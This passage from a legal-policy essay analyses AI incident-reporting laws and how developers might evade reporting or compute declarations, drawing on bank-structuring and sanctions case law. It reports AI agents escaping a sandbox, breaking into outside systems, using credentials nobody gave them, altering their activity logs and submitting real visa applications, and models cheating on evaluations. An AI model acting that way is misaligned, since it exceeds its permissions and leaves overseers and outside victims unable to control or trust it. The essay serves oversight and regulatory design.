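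A separate duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures works better than treating a developer as knowing whatever a proper check would have revealed. The authority can enforce this duty by inspecting the procedures, without having to prove that an incident happened, and a company that looked properly and missed something has not violated it. Treating the developer as knowing would start the reporting clock even if nobody checked, but it can be unfair. The Australian agent's task was to research medical spending, so a connection to a medical statistics site would have looked normal, and only a close review of what it did there would have raised concern.

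### Relabelling

A developer that knows every fact can still decide that the facts don't amount to an incident. The deception category leaves room for this because it depends on judgements about what a model's behaviour demonstrates and whether the resulting increase in catastrophic risk is material. Honest safety teams could disagree on these judgements, and a dishonest team could easily avoid reporting an event by calling it a testing error in an internal memo.

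Arnold and Llerena add that the law gets the order wrong, because it requires a report only after the developer has established that an event indicates greater danger to the public. This is often unclear until someone investigates, and the purpose of a report is to get the regulator to start that investigation.

The solution is to define incidents by observable events. A report could be due if a model enters or changes an outside computer system without the owner's permission, obtains network access that its developer had blocked, uses credentials that nobody gave it, alters the logs of its own activity, or keeps running after an instruction to stop. An engineer can check for each of these in records, usually with a yes-or-no answer. The Hugging Face incident involved at least the first four.

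The table shows how the first of these triggers, unauthorised entry, applies to the events of 2026. Probably none of these events was a critical safety incident as the state laws define it, though the Hugging Face event came closest.

| Event | How it came to light | Unauthorised entry into an outside system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | The victim detected it | Yes |
| OpenAI agents at the Medicare portal, June | OpenAI reviewed its past activity | Yes |
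| OpenAI agents on a German website, May | Reuters reported it | Yes, if they took it over as reported |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems, May | Outside researchers found it | Disputed; an unsuccessful attempt would not count |
| Claude models in three organisations' systems | Anthropic reviewed its past tests | Yes |
| A model by Anthropic filing visa applications, May and August | Anthropic disclosed it | Doubtful |

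The visa case is the hardest to classify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form. When the form wouldn't load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The website accepts forms from anyone, so the model may not have entered anything without permission, but most regulators would want to know that a test had reached a real government office. No list of events will be complete, so a drafter should add a general category for unintended actions that affect people outside the company. Companies would again have to use some judgement about what to report, but much less than under a test of catastrophic risk.

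Another limit is that observable events don't settle disputes over what happened, which is what the researchers and OpenAI disagreed about in the RubyGems case. Observable events do narrow such a dispute, because the parties would be arguing about whether an agent tried to exploit a flaw, which logs can show, rather than whether the attempt was serious.

The exception for evaluations makes sense when, for example, a model deceives its developer in a test of deception. But after an incident, a company can describe the purpose of a test so broadly that the exception covers whatever the model did. A law could prevent this by exempting only behaviour that the developer described in the test plan beforehand and whose effects stayed inside the test environment. Under that rule, OpenAI's test would have been exempt until the models reached the internet.

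### Proposals to widen California's definition

California's legislators chose the law's harm conditions deliberately. The San Francisco Public Press reported that they weakened a provision on hacking so that companies had to report hacking only when someone suffered physical harm, while New York's bill at the time also covered incidents with the potential for serious harm. New York later amended its law to match California's. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation, so the state can't easily correct the definition without a new statute.

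Arnold and Llerena propose several changes to laws like SB 53. Developers would have to report the theft of a model or the loss of control over one even if it caused no harm. Deception or loss of control alone would require a report, and so would unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. An agency could refine these categories and investigate. They note that current reports need contain little more than the date and a brief summary, from which a regulator would not learn how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long OpenAI took to notice.

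The narrow definitions would still apply to heavier duties. A legislator can require many reports if each takes an hour to write, but should require an outside audit only after a grave event. This answers the objection that a wider definition treats every mishap as a disaster.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, giving state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes in the law, including a wider duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The proposals under consideration include a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover events like the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

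According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agencies' report of 18 November recommends expanded incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing during training and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are recommendations, so SB 53's definition stays as it is until the legislature changes it. Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

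### Delay

OpenAI said it took a month to inform Australia because it wanted to complete its investigation and send a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The wish to be thorough is understandable, but any company that wanted to delay a report would give the same reason, and an authority would struggle to tell whether it was sincere.

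How long a developer can wait before reporting depends on when the reporting period starts as well as how long it lasts. The table applies existing rules to the Australian dates as if each rule had covered the incident, although none of the American rules did. It assumes that what OpenAI found on 11 August was enough to support a reasonable belief.

| Rule | Start of the clock | Last day to report |
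|---|---|---|
| California | Discovery of the incident | 26 August |
| New York | Determination or reasonable belief | 14 August |
| Illinois | Reasonable belief | 14 August |
| EU code of practice, cybersecurity breaches | Awareness that the model was involved | 16 August |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, general limit | Awareness, with a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one | 26 August |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None stated; "without undue delay" | No fixed date |

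OpenAI's notice of 10 September would have missed every fixed deadline. It is unclear whether 30 days is an "undue" delay under Article 55, and a company with a large investigation under way could reasonably argue that it isn't.

A reporting deadline is easiest to abuse when it runs only from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, because the developer controls when that happens. It could, for example, leave the decision to a committee that meets once a quarter. New York avoids this by adding reasonable belief as a second trigger, though the words "whichever comes first" would have ruled out the argument that a company may choose the later one. A deadline that runs only from proof of cause has a similar weakness. The EU reduces it for high-risk systems by accepting a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains.

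The firm also points out that Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete report first and complete it later. This removes the best excuse for delay, because the first notice needs only the date, the systems affected and whether the danger continues, and the company can send it while its engineers are still working. Arnold and Llerena suggest the same approach when a full report would interfere with stopping the incident. They would accept slower deadlines for many events, including the Hugging Face incident, so that companies can concentrate on repairs. Slower deadlines are reasonable for the detailed report, but the first notice still needs to come quickly, because the Australian government could not protect its portal from a flaw it had not heard of.

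The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, includes early warning among the aims of reporting. Early warning requires a recipient who is ready for it. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox, which staff checked once a day. The agency read the message on 11 September, told the country's cybersecurity service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays inside the government. A statute should therefore name the office that receives reports and the channel for sending them. It should also require notice to the victim, because the state laws direct reports only to authorities, which can't patch a foreign victim's servers.

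Federal officials have begun to build such a channel. According to Hoefer, the White House's new AI task force said after the visa incident that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. Without a defined event and starting point, it is hard to say when a company has failed to report "immediately", even though the word sounds stricter than 72 hours.

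### Splitting

A developer can also make an incident look smaller by dividing it, because the state laws measure catastrophic harm by a "single incident". Suppose a model, acting on its own, defrauds 10,000 companies of $200,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the definition's $1 billion threshold, but each loss falls far below the threshold if the developer treats each victim as a separate incident.

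EU cybersecurity implementing rules from October 2024 require cloud providers, data centres and other digital businesses to report significant incidents. Smaller incidents count together as one significant incident if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together have caused or could cause a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. At a company large enough for the €500,000 limit to apply, three outages within six months that cost €200,000 each and come from the same faulty update would have to be reported.

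The rule applies regardless of motive. A company that splits an incident into smaller ones to avoid reporting it gains nothing, and a company that did have three small incidents has to report a pattern that the authority probably ought to know about.

The rule needs adapting for AI. Financial loss to the provider is a poor measure, because a developer may lose nothing when its model breaks into someone else's system. A count of events or affected organisations would be a better measure. The 20 visa applications, for example, caused no reported loss, but they formed a pattern of unauthorised submissions to a government over several months.

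"Root cause" is harder. OpenAI's agents were involved in four known events between May and July. An engineer might attribute them to different causes, such as a flaw in Artifactory that let the agents out in one case and a weakness in a government server that let them in during another. A safety researcher might attribute them all to the models' tendency to get around any obstacle between them and an answer. If the law leaves this open, developers will prefer the engineer's version. A drafter could instead require incidents to be added together when the same model, or models derived from it, did the same kind of thing, such as entering an outside system, within six months. This again replaces a judgement with something that can be checked in records.

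Aggregation also helps with warning signs. Mission Local reports that OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, and Axios found that the company saw warnings weeks before the July breach. Each sign may have looked too small to report. The outside investigation doesn't establish what OpenAI should have concluded from these signs, because it covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or response.

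### Objections to a wider duty

Some wider definitions could overwhelm an authority with reports. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so a duty to report every attempt at deception would produce thousands of notices that nobody reads. Triggers based on effects outside the company would produce far fewer. Anthropic's review found three incidents in more than 140,000 test runs. Even if other developers had ten times as many, a small staff could read them all.

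Near misses lie between these extremes. GovAI wants developers to report them, and Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. A blocked attempt to leave a sandbox is useful to know about, because the next one may succeed, but it doesn't need its own report within 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports and file them periodically, which also reduces the work of reporting. A quarterly total of blocked escapes, with a description of any new method, would give the authority most of what it needs. But a company could hide a serious event in a total, so any event that had effects outside the company should be reported separately.

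The more troubling objection is that the duty may punish the companies that investigate most. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, warns that the worst outcome would be companies hiding flaws because they expect a report to trigger punishment or a shutdown.

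Recent events partly support him. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies informed the Commission before their incidents became public. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating both by October. The Commission had asked only for information and had found no violation. Still, a rival that had never reviewed its own tests would have had nothing to disclose and would have received no such questions.

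A duty to detect incidents helps because it removes the advantage of not looking. If every large developer must search its records, a careful company no longer stands out for having found something. Requiring companies to report more types of events without also requiring them to look could make matters worse, since each new type of reportable event gives them another reason not to check.

Confidentiality can also support the duty to report. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a company can report a weakness without revealing it to attackers or competitors. But secrecy also keeps reports from outsiders who could help. Outside experts contributed much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face attack, and researchers with no access to OpenAI found the activity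 at RubyGems. A state could publish a short account after the developer has fixed the flaw and keep only the technical details secret. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body, likewise supports getting timely information to the right recipients, a narrower aim than informing the public.

Legislators can also reduce the legal risk a company takes by reporting. The Commission states that a report on a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. GovAI proposes going further by testing safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. Under a long-standing model in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days normally escapes a penalty, but the protection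 doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

An AI version of the safe harbour could spare a developer a fine for having missed an old incident if it finds the incident through its own review, reports it within the deadline, preserves the records and answers questions. The developer would lose this protection if its staff already knew about the incident, or if it reported only after a victim or a journalist had made contact. The safe harbour should not limit victims' claims, because Hugging Face's losses are the same whether or not OpenAI was candid about them.

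No AI law has tried this, so it is uncertain whether it would produce more reports. That makes GovAI's proposal for pilots sensible. If a safe harbour is too generous, a company could report routinely to gain immunity and change nothing. GovAI therefore also wants developers to plan how they will fix each failure and regulators to check that they have fixed it.

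## What state of mind should the prohibition require?

The authority gets no report whether a developer overlooks an incident or arranges never to see one. It needs the report either way, so the rules on what to count and report can treat the two cases alike. Penalties have to reflect the difference, so legislators have to decide what the authority must prove about what people at the company knew and wanted before it can fine or prosecute anyone for circumvention.

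### Six levels of fault

Suppose a law requires a compute declaration for every training project above 10^26 operations and penalises anyone who splits a project and so leaves it undeclared. A manager gives half of a 1.6 × 10^26-operation project to a sister company, and neither company files a declaration. The table shows what the authority would have to prove about the manager under six possible standards.

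| Standard | What the authority must prove |
|---|---|
| Liability without fault | Only that the manager divided the project and nobody declared it |
| Negligence | The manager didn't realise that the two halves counted as one project, but should have |
| Recklessness | The manager saw a substantial risk that a reportable project would go undeclared, and took it without justification |
| Knowledge | The manager knew that the project would go undeclared, even if the reason for dividing it was the sister company's idle chips |
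| Specific intent | The manager divided the project so that nobody would have to declare it |
| Wilfulness | The manager did this and also knew that the law forbids it |

The entries for negligence and recklessness follow the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. The Supreme Court used the Code's definitions in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces.

The other standards concern what the manager understood and wanted with regard to the project and the declaration, while wilfulness also requires knowledge of the law. A manager who has never heard of the ban on dividing projects can have specific intent but can't act wilfully in this sense. Courts also often use "wilful" to mean just "deliberate", so leaving the word undefined in a statute invites a dispute over its meaning, as happened in American banking law.

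### Structuring and the Ratzlaf case

A 1970 act and Treasury regulations require American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The Treasury could have required customers to file reports too, but it put the duty on banks alone, so a customer who split up a large sum broke no reporting duty of his own.

Prosecutors tried to convict such customers under general laws against concealing facts from the government or causing someone else's offence. Appeals courts disagreed about whether those laws applied. In 1985 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, overturned the conviction of Anzalone, who had bought a dozen cheques totalling about $100,000. The court found that he had no duty to tell the bank what he was doing. Two sister companies that divided a training project in California could offer much the same defence today.

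Congress closed the gap in 1986 by forbidding anyone to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the bank's report. A Senate report gave the example of a person who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cheques at different banks, with the specific intent that neither bank would file a report. Someone who did the same for any other reason would commit no offence.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what the government had to prove beyond that intent. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in October 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. Ratzlaf then went from bank to bank buying cheques for $9,500 each. When one bank told him that buying two at once would require a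 report, he cancelled the purchase. A jury convicted him.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports. But the criminal penalty applied to a person "willfully violating" the act, and the trial judge had told the jury that Ratzlaf didn't need to know that structuring was illegal. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that the ban already required a purpose of evading reports, so "willfully" had to require something more, namely knowledge that structuring is unlawful. She didn't think structuring was so obviously wrong that everyone would know it was illegal. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to make a tax audit less likely, and other depositors might fear that a report would lead burglars or a former spouse to learn about their money.

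Justice Harry Blackmun replied that ignorance of the law is normally no excuse, and that people who structure cash to avoid a report know that the government regulates large cash transactions, so they have been warned. He also rejected Ginsburg's comparison with lawful tax avoidance, because evading a report deprives the government of all the information the report was meant to provide.

Ten appeals courts had taken Blackmun's view. Only the First Circuit had disagreed, in *United States v. Aversa* (1993), where two men admitted knowing about the banks' reports but said they hadn't known that structuring was a crime. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring* explains that even that court would have convicted someone who recklessly disregarded a legal duty.

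Congress sided with Blackmun less than nine months after the ruling. In September 1994 it gave the structuring ban its own penalty, up to five years in prison for "whoever violates this section", and left out "willfully". That penalty is still in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Prosecutors must prove the purpose of evading a report, which implies that the accused knew a report was required, but not that the accused knew structuring was a crime.

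### What the difference would mean for a training project

If the manager wrote to a colleague that nobody would have to file as long as each half stayed below 10^26, that message would be strong evidence of specific intent. To prove wilfulness, the authority would need a second message showing that the manager knew the law forbids dividing a project to avoid filing.

Lawyers can supply a company's defence, although a large legal department might also make the second message easier to find. Ginsburg noted that good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice might disprove intent in related reporting offences, and a developer whose lawyer had mistakenly approved the division could say that it believed the division was lawful. The lawyer's opinion would not help under a standard of specific intent like the one Congress chose in 1994, because the company would still have divided the project to avoid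 filing.

Blackmun also explained why a wilfulness requirement is especially damaging to a rule against circumvention. A bank that knows about its duty to report and doesn't file must know that it is breaking the law, but a customer can know about the bank's duty and still think he has found a lawful way around it. A developer that uses 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train a model by itself and doesn't report it is in the bank's position, while one that divides the work is in the customer's.

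The best argument for wilfulness is that the rules for counting compute are complicated. American courts require knowledge of the law for tax crimes largely because tax law is complicated, and Blackmun thought the cash rules too simple to justify the same requirement. But specific intent already protects a developer that misreads the compute rules and sincerely believes its project is below the threshold, because it has not divided the project to avoid a declaration. Requiring wilfulness would add protection mainly for companies that knew they were avoiding a declaration.

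### Intent to mislead: the vehicle-safety law

Vehicle makers in the United States must report information about possible safety defects. Since 2000, the U.S. Code's *Criminal Penalties* has allowed up to 15 years in prison for someone who violates the general false-statements law when reporting, with the "specific intention of misleading" the Secretary of Transportation about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone. The Attorney General may prosecute only at the Secretary's request.

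The section also exempts people from its criminal penalties if they didn't know at the time that the violation would result in a fatal or serious accident, and if they correct the false or missing report within a reasonable time. This is generous, since it protects even someone who meant to mislead the regulator, but it gives a person who has lied a reason to tell the truth before the defect hurts anyone else.

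An AI law could adopt the correction rule almost unchanged for incident reports. The rest of the section would suit an AI law less well, because prosecutors must prove deliberate deception, a purpose of misleading the regulator and a serious injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so an AI law with the same conditions would not have applied even if OpenAI had lied to a regulator about it. The section also builds on the general false-statement law, so a copy of it would do little against companies that split up a training project and argued, as Anzalone did, that they had no duty to disclose the split.

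### Accepting the possibility: EU sanctions law

European sanctions law doesn't require a purpose of evasion. The leading case concerned a furnace that, according to a German indictment, Mohsen Afrasiabi arranged to buy from a German manufacturer on behalf of Iran's missile programme. The official customer was an engineering company in Tehran that was not on the sanctions list. The manufacturer's director knew what the furnace was for and concealed this from the export authority, and his company delivered it in July 2007.

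An EU regulation prohibited directly or indirectly making resources available to listed organisations. It separately prohibited participating "knowingly and intentionally" in activities whose object or effect was to circumvent that ban. At a German court's request, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted these words in its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 21 December 2011*, usually called *Afrasiabi*.

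The court defined circumvention as conduct that appears lawful and avoids the elements of the main offence, but has the aim or result of frustrating the ban. Judges decide this from objective factors. The court also required both knowledge and intent. It held that a person has both if he deliberately seeks to circumvent the ban, or if he is aware that his participation may have that effect "and he accepts that possibility".

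Continental lawyers call this second form of intent *dolus eventualis*. It resembles recklessness because in both cases a person sees a risk and goes ahead. But the Model Penal Code's version of recklessness requires a substantial and unjustified risk, while the European court required only that circumvention was possible and that the person accepted that possibility. On the usual understanding, someone who seriously trusts that circumvention won't happen has not accepted the possibility.

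The EU's sanctions against Russia originally used the same formula, which the European Commission (2024) quotes in its guidance for companies. In 2024 the EU extended the wording to people who don't seek circumvention but are aware that their participation may lead to it and accept that possibility. Better Regulation reproduces the new wording from a Council decision. The court had read the same rule into the shorter text 13 years earlier, so the extension changed less than it seems to. It probably still helps, since more exporters read the regulations than the case law.

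Small differences in wording could matter more. The court relied on the word "and" to require both knowledge and intent. Another EU sanctions decision says "knowingly or intentionally", so knowledge alone might be enough there (legislation.gov.uk reproduces the decision's final chapter as *General and Final Provisions*).

For a training project, the European standard would cover people whom the American structuring law misses. Suppose the sister company's director wants only the fee and doesn't care whether anyone files, but suspects that she received half a model because the parent company wants to stay below the threshold. American law punishes people who assist in structuring only if they also act for the purpose of evading a report, which she does not. In the EU she would be liable, because she is aware of the possible effect and accepts it. The same reasoning could apply to a cloud provider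 or a law firm. This reach is useful, but it also creates a risk for honest suppliers, since almost anyone who rents out chips can imagine that a customer might be dividing a project.

The Iran regulation required more fault for circumventing the main ban than for breaking it. People who broke the ban escaped liability only if they neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect they were breaking it, which is close to a negligence standard. Circumvention required knowledge and intent. The higher standard makes sense because conduct that looks lawful gives people less warning that they may be doing wrong.

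### What intent can and cannot do for a vague law

A developer accused of circumvention will probably argue that the word is too vague. In the United States this is a constitutional argument, because a law must give people fair notice of what it forbids and give officials clear enough standards to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Illinois village's ordinance that required a licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that sold pipes and coloured cigarette papers argued that the wording was too vague, and lost without a dissenting vote. The court said that the vagueness of business regulation is generally judged less strictly, because companies have reason to read the law before they act and can often ask the authority what a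 rule means. It treated this ordinance as close to a criminal law, but found it clear enough for the shop even under the stricter test. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* quotes the court as adding that a requirement of knowledge "may mitigate a law's vagueness", especially with regard to notice of what is prohibited.

According to Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, the decision sorts laws by "blunt categorizations". Courts review criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional rights more strictly than civil laws, economic regulation and laws with an intent requirement. At the strict end, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against loitering in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), noting that it was a criminal law with no mental element, unlike a rule for businesses that requires knowledge.

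Requiring intent helps with fair notice because someone who sets out to avoid a declaration knows about it and can hardly claim to have had no warning. But *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, objects that such requirements usually concern knowledge of the facts, not knowledge that the law applies to them. For example, a manager can know every detail of two training runs and still not know whether they count as one project.

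This objection seems decisive against a clause that says only "no developer shall intentionally circumvent this Act", because nobody can tell what it means to intend circumvention without knowing which acts count as circumvention. Also requiring a purpose of avoiding a declaration doesn't solve the problem, since a company that trains a smaller model to avoid a declaration has that purpose and has done nothing wrong.

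The justices faced this problem in Ginsburg's example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week to avoid an audit. Ginsburg assumed that this was structuring. Blackmun doubted it, because these might be two real deposits rather than one split in half. The shopkeeper's wish to avoid an audit would not show which they were.

Drafters can reduce the problem by naming the prohibited acts. In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law on drug paraphernalia that listed items and gave objective criteria for judging others. The Court also read a knowledge requirement into the law and said this helped to avoid vagueness. A compute law could list acts such as dividing one model's training between companies. It could also give criteria for judging less obvious arrangements, such as who pays for the work and who receives the finished weights.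 The authority would then have to prove intent to do something the law describes.

### How a company comes to know something

At an AI developer, the people who know the size of a training run, the people who negotiate with a sister company and the people who file declarations may never meet. American courts have two doctrines that make it harder for a company to escape liability by dividing knowledge among its staff or by avoiding it.

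The first is wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech*. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a French company's deep fryer. It used a fryer bought in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying, and he found no problem. The court held that a person is wilfully blind if he believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Pentalpha met both conditions. Mere indifference to a known risk would not have been enough.

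This was a civil patent case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) concluded that the ruling could let wilful blindness satisfy the knowledge requirement of every federal crime that has one.

The sister company's director would be wilfully blind if she believed that she was training half of a larger model and asked the parent to leave the project's total size out of the contract, but not if she merely failed to ask about the size. A developer that obtains a legal opinion on each half of a project without telling the lawyers that it will merge the halves acts much as Pentalpha did.

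The same test applies to incidents. An executive who hears that an agent has probably escaped its test environment and has the logs deleted without reading them is wilfully blind. A company that never kept logs usually isn't wilfully blind, so the rules also need a separate duty to look for incidents.

The second doctrine, collective knowledge, comes from a case about unfiled cash reports, the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their work, so if one employee knew part of the reporting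 rule and another knew the rest, the bank knew the rule.

The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction, reasoning that a company should not be able to plead ignorance just because its knowledge is divided among departments. It also rejected the bank's claim that it lacked fair warning, because the regulations defined a transaction as a physical transfer of currency and the teller had handed over the money in a single transfer each time.

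The case is weaker support for collective knowledge than it first appears, because the jury could have convicted the bank based on what one employee knew. A former teller testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer".

In a divided training project, one engineer may know that the parent company used 8 × 10^25 operations, another that the sister company used the same amount, and a third that someone will merge the results. Under the First Circuit's reasoning, the company knows that the project crossed the threshold, because the three engineers together know the facts that show it.

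Purposes can't be combined in this way. If three people each know part of the truth and none wants anything improper, they don't collectively want to avoid a declaration. In 2010, in a fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge into a guilty state of mind for the company.

The First Circuit didn't need to add up employees' purposes, because it accepted that a company acts wilfully if it shows "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The trial judge had told jurors to consider how the bank trained its staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings. They could also consider the bank's later conduct. It learned in August 1984 that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, then waited nine months to report them. But this approach fits less well with a statute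 that requires a purpose of avoiding a report than with one that says "willfully", because a company can be indifferent to its duties without trying to avoid a report.

### Is specific intent worth its cost?

If the prohibition requires specific intent, an engineer who makes a technical decision without thinking about the declaration has little to fear. Developers pause runs when training becomes unstable, move work to wherever chips are free, and reuse the weights of abandoned models. Any of these decisions could look like evasion to an outsider who sees only the compute figures. If negligence were enough to break the rule, a cautious company would want a lawyer to approve many of them.

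Critics answer that intent is too hard to prove. Blackmun predicted that the *Ratzlaf* ruling would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases", though he meant proving that the accused knew the law. Ordinary intent is easier to infer. Ratzlaf bought eight cheques for $9,500 each and cancelled purchases when a bank mentioned a report, and it is hard to think of any reason for this except to avoid the report. Corporate decisions are usually more ambiguous. If a company divides a project a week after its lawyers circulate a memo about the threshold, a jury may suspect evasion, but the company can say that its sister company's chips became free that week.

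Requiring specific intent also discourages companies from keeping written records. A well-advised company will tell its staff not to write about thresholds, and proving wilful blindness won't help the authority, because wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge of a fact but not for a purpose. A negligence standard encourages companies to keep good records, because they can use them to show that they were careful.

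Motives are mixed only when a person or company that intends to avoid the report also has a reason unrelated to it. The depositor who hides money from a former spouse doesn't meet that test. Her reason is private, but her plan works only because the bank doesn't file a report, so she intends to avoid the report. The same is true of a developer that divides a project to keep its plans from leaking out of a government office.

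Suppose that dividing the project saves $5 million because the sister company has idle chips, but the parent also wants to avoid declaring the project. Whether the prohibition applies depends on how the drafter words the purpose requirement.

| Wording | Result for the parent company |
|---|---|
| "Solely" to avoid a declaration | Not liable, because the saving is real |
| "Primarily" to avoid a declaration | Liable if avoiding the declaration mattered more than the saving |
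| Would not otherwise have divided the project | Liable if $5 million would not have been reason enough |
| Avoidance was "one of the main purposes" | Liable if avoidance weighed heavily in the decision |
| "In whole or in part" to avoid a declaration | Liable |

The last wording has a precedent in American money-laundering law. Under the jury instruction in the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2123*, jurors decide whether the accused knew that a transaction was designed "in whole or in part" to avoid a report. That test suits the movement of criminal money, but it could make a developer liable because one executive remarked that an arrangement would also save some paperwork. "Solely" is worse, because any company can find a second reason for what it did. "One of the main purposes", which is close to Britain's rule on avoiding bank-account reports, is probably the best compromise.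 A test based on what the company would otherwise have done is more precise in theory, but the company controls most of the evidence needed to apply it.

### Filing without fault, penalties with intent

Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by separating the duty to file from the penalty for avoiding it. A civil disregard rule would treat a divided project as one project whenever the objective facts showed it was one, regardless of intent. The companies would then have to file, but they would face a penalty for circumvention only if the authority proved that avoiding the declaration was one of their main purposes.

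Other laws already make a similar distinction between consequences that require no proof of fault and penalties that do. American importers owe customs duties regardless of fault, but face penalties only if they were at least negligent. Article 80 of the EU AI Act lets an authority correct a wrong classification without proving motive, and reserves automatic fines for deliberate circumvention. Even in *Ratzlaf*, Ginsburg pointed out that Congress had allowed civil forfeiture of structured money without proof of wilfulness. The American merger rule disregards a device only if the parties used it to avoid the law, so it is not a precedent for the civil part.

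The separation also suits the law on vagueness. The civil rule regulates businesses and only requires them to file, so American courts would probably tolerate fairly broad wording, particularly if companies could ask the authority how it applies. The penalty could be limited to listed acts and require specific intent.

| Conduct | Must someone declare the project? | Penalty for circumvention? |
|---|---|---|
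| Dividing a project because chips are idle, without realising that the halves count together | Yes | No |
| Dividing it for the same reason and being glad to avoid a declaration | Yes | Only if avoidance was a main purpose |
| Dividing it to avoid a declaration, unaware that the law forbids this | Yes | Yes |
| Dividing it to avoid a declaration after a lawyer mistakenly approved | Yes | Yes |
| Training a smaller model to avoid a declaration | No | No |

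Drafters could still accidentally create liability without fault. If a disregard rule treats two companies as one developer from the start of training, they may have missed a filing deadline before they learned that the rule applied to them. An ordinary late-filing penalty would then punish an honest mistake. The statute should start the filing period when the companies know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that the rule covers their project, and at the latest when the authority tells them so. A company that still does not file in time is then liable for failing to file, and the authority does not have to prove why the company divided the project.

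For incidents, the civil part would be a duty to keep records and look for incidents, and a company with inadequate procedures would be ordered to improve them. The penalty for circumvention would apply to a company that deleted logs or switched off monitoring to avoid learning of something it would have to report.

The strongest objection to requiring proof of a purpose to avoid declaration is that some companies will gamble. If an authority discovers one divided project in three, and can prove that purpose in a quarter of those cases, a company that deliberately divides its work to avoid declaring it faces a penalty only one time in twelve. The rest of the time, the worst outcome is that it files late. A legislator who finds these odds too favourable could require specific intent only for criminal penalties and use the *Afrasiabi* standard for civil fines. A company would then be liable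 for a fine if it knew that dividing the work might leave a reportable project undeclared and accepted that risk. This would catch more of the companies that gamble, but also some managers who had good engineering reasons for the division and decided not to worry about the declaration.

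## Do the rules follow work that is moved abroad or kept inside a company?

A company can be penalised for dividing its work to avoid a declaration, but only if the law applies to its model. Suppose a developer has a foreign subsidiary train a model in an overseas data centre, using 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a single run, and lets only its own staff use the result. The count is undisputed, but the company argues that the model has no connection with the state or market whose law requires the report.

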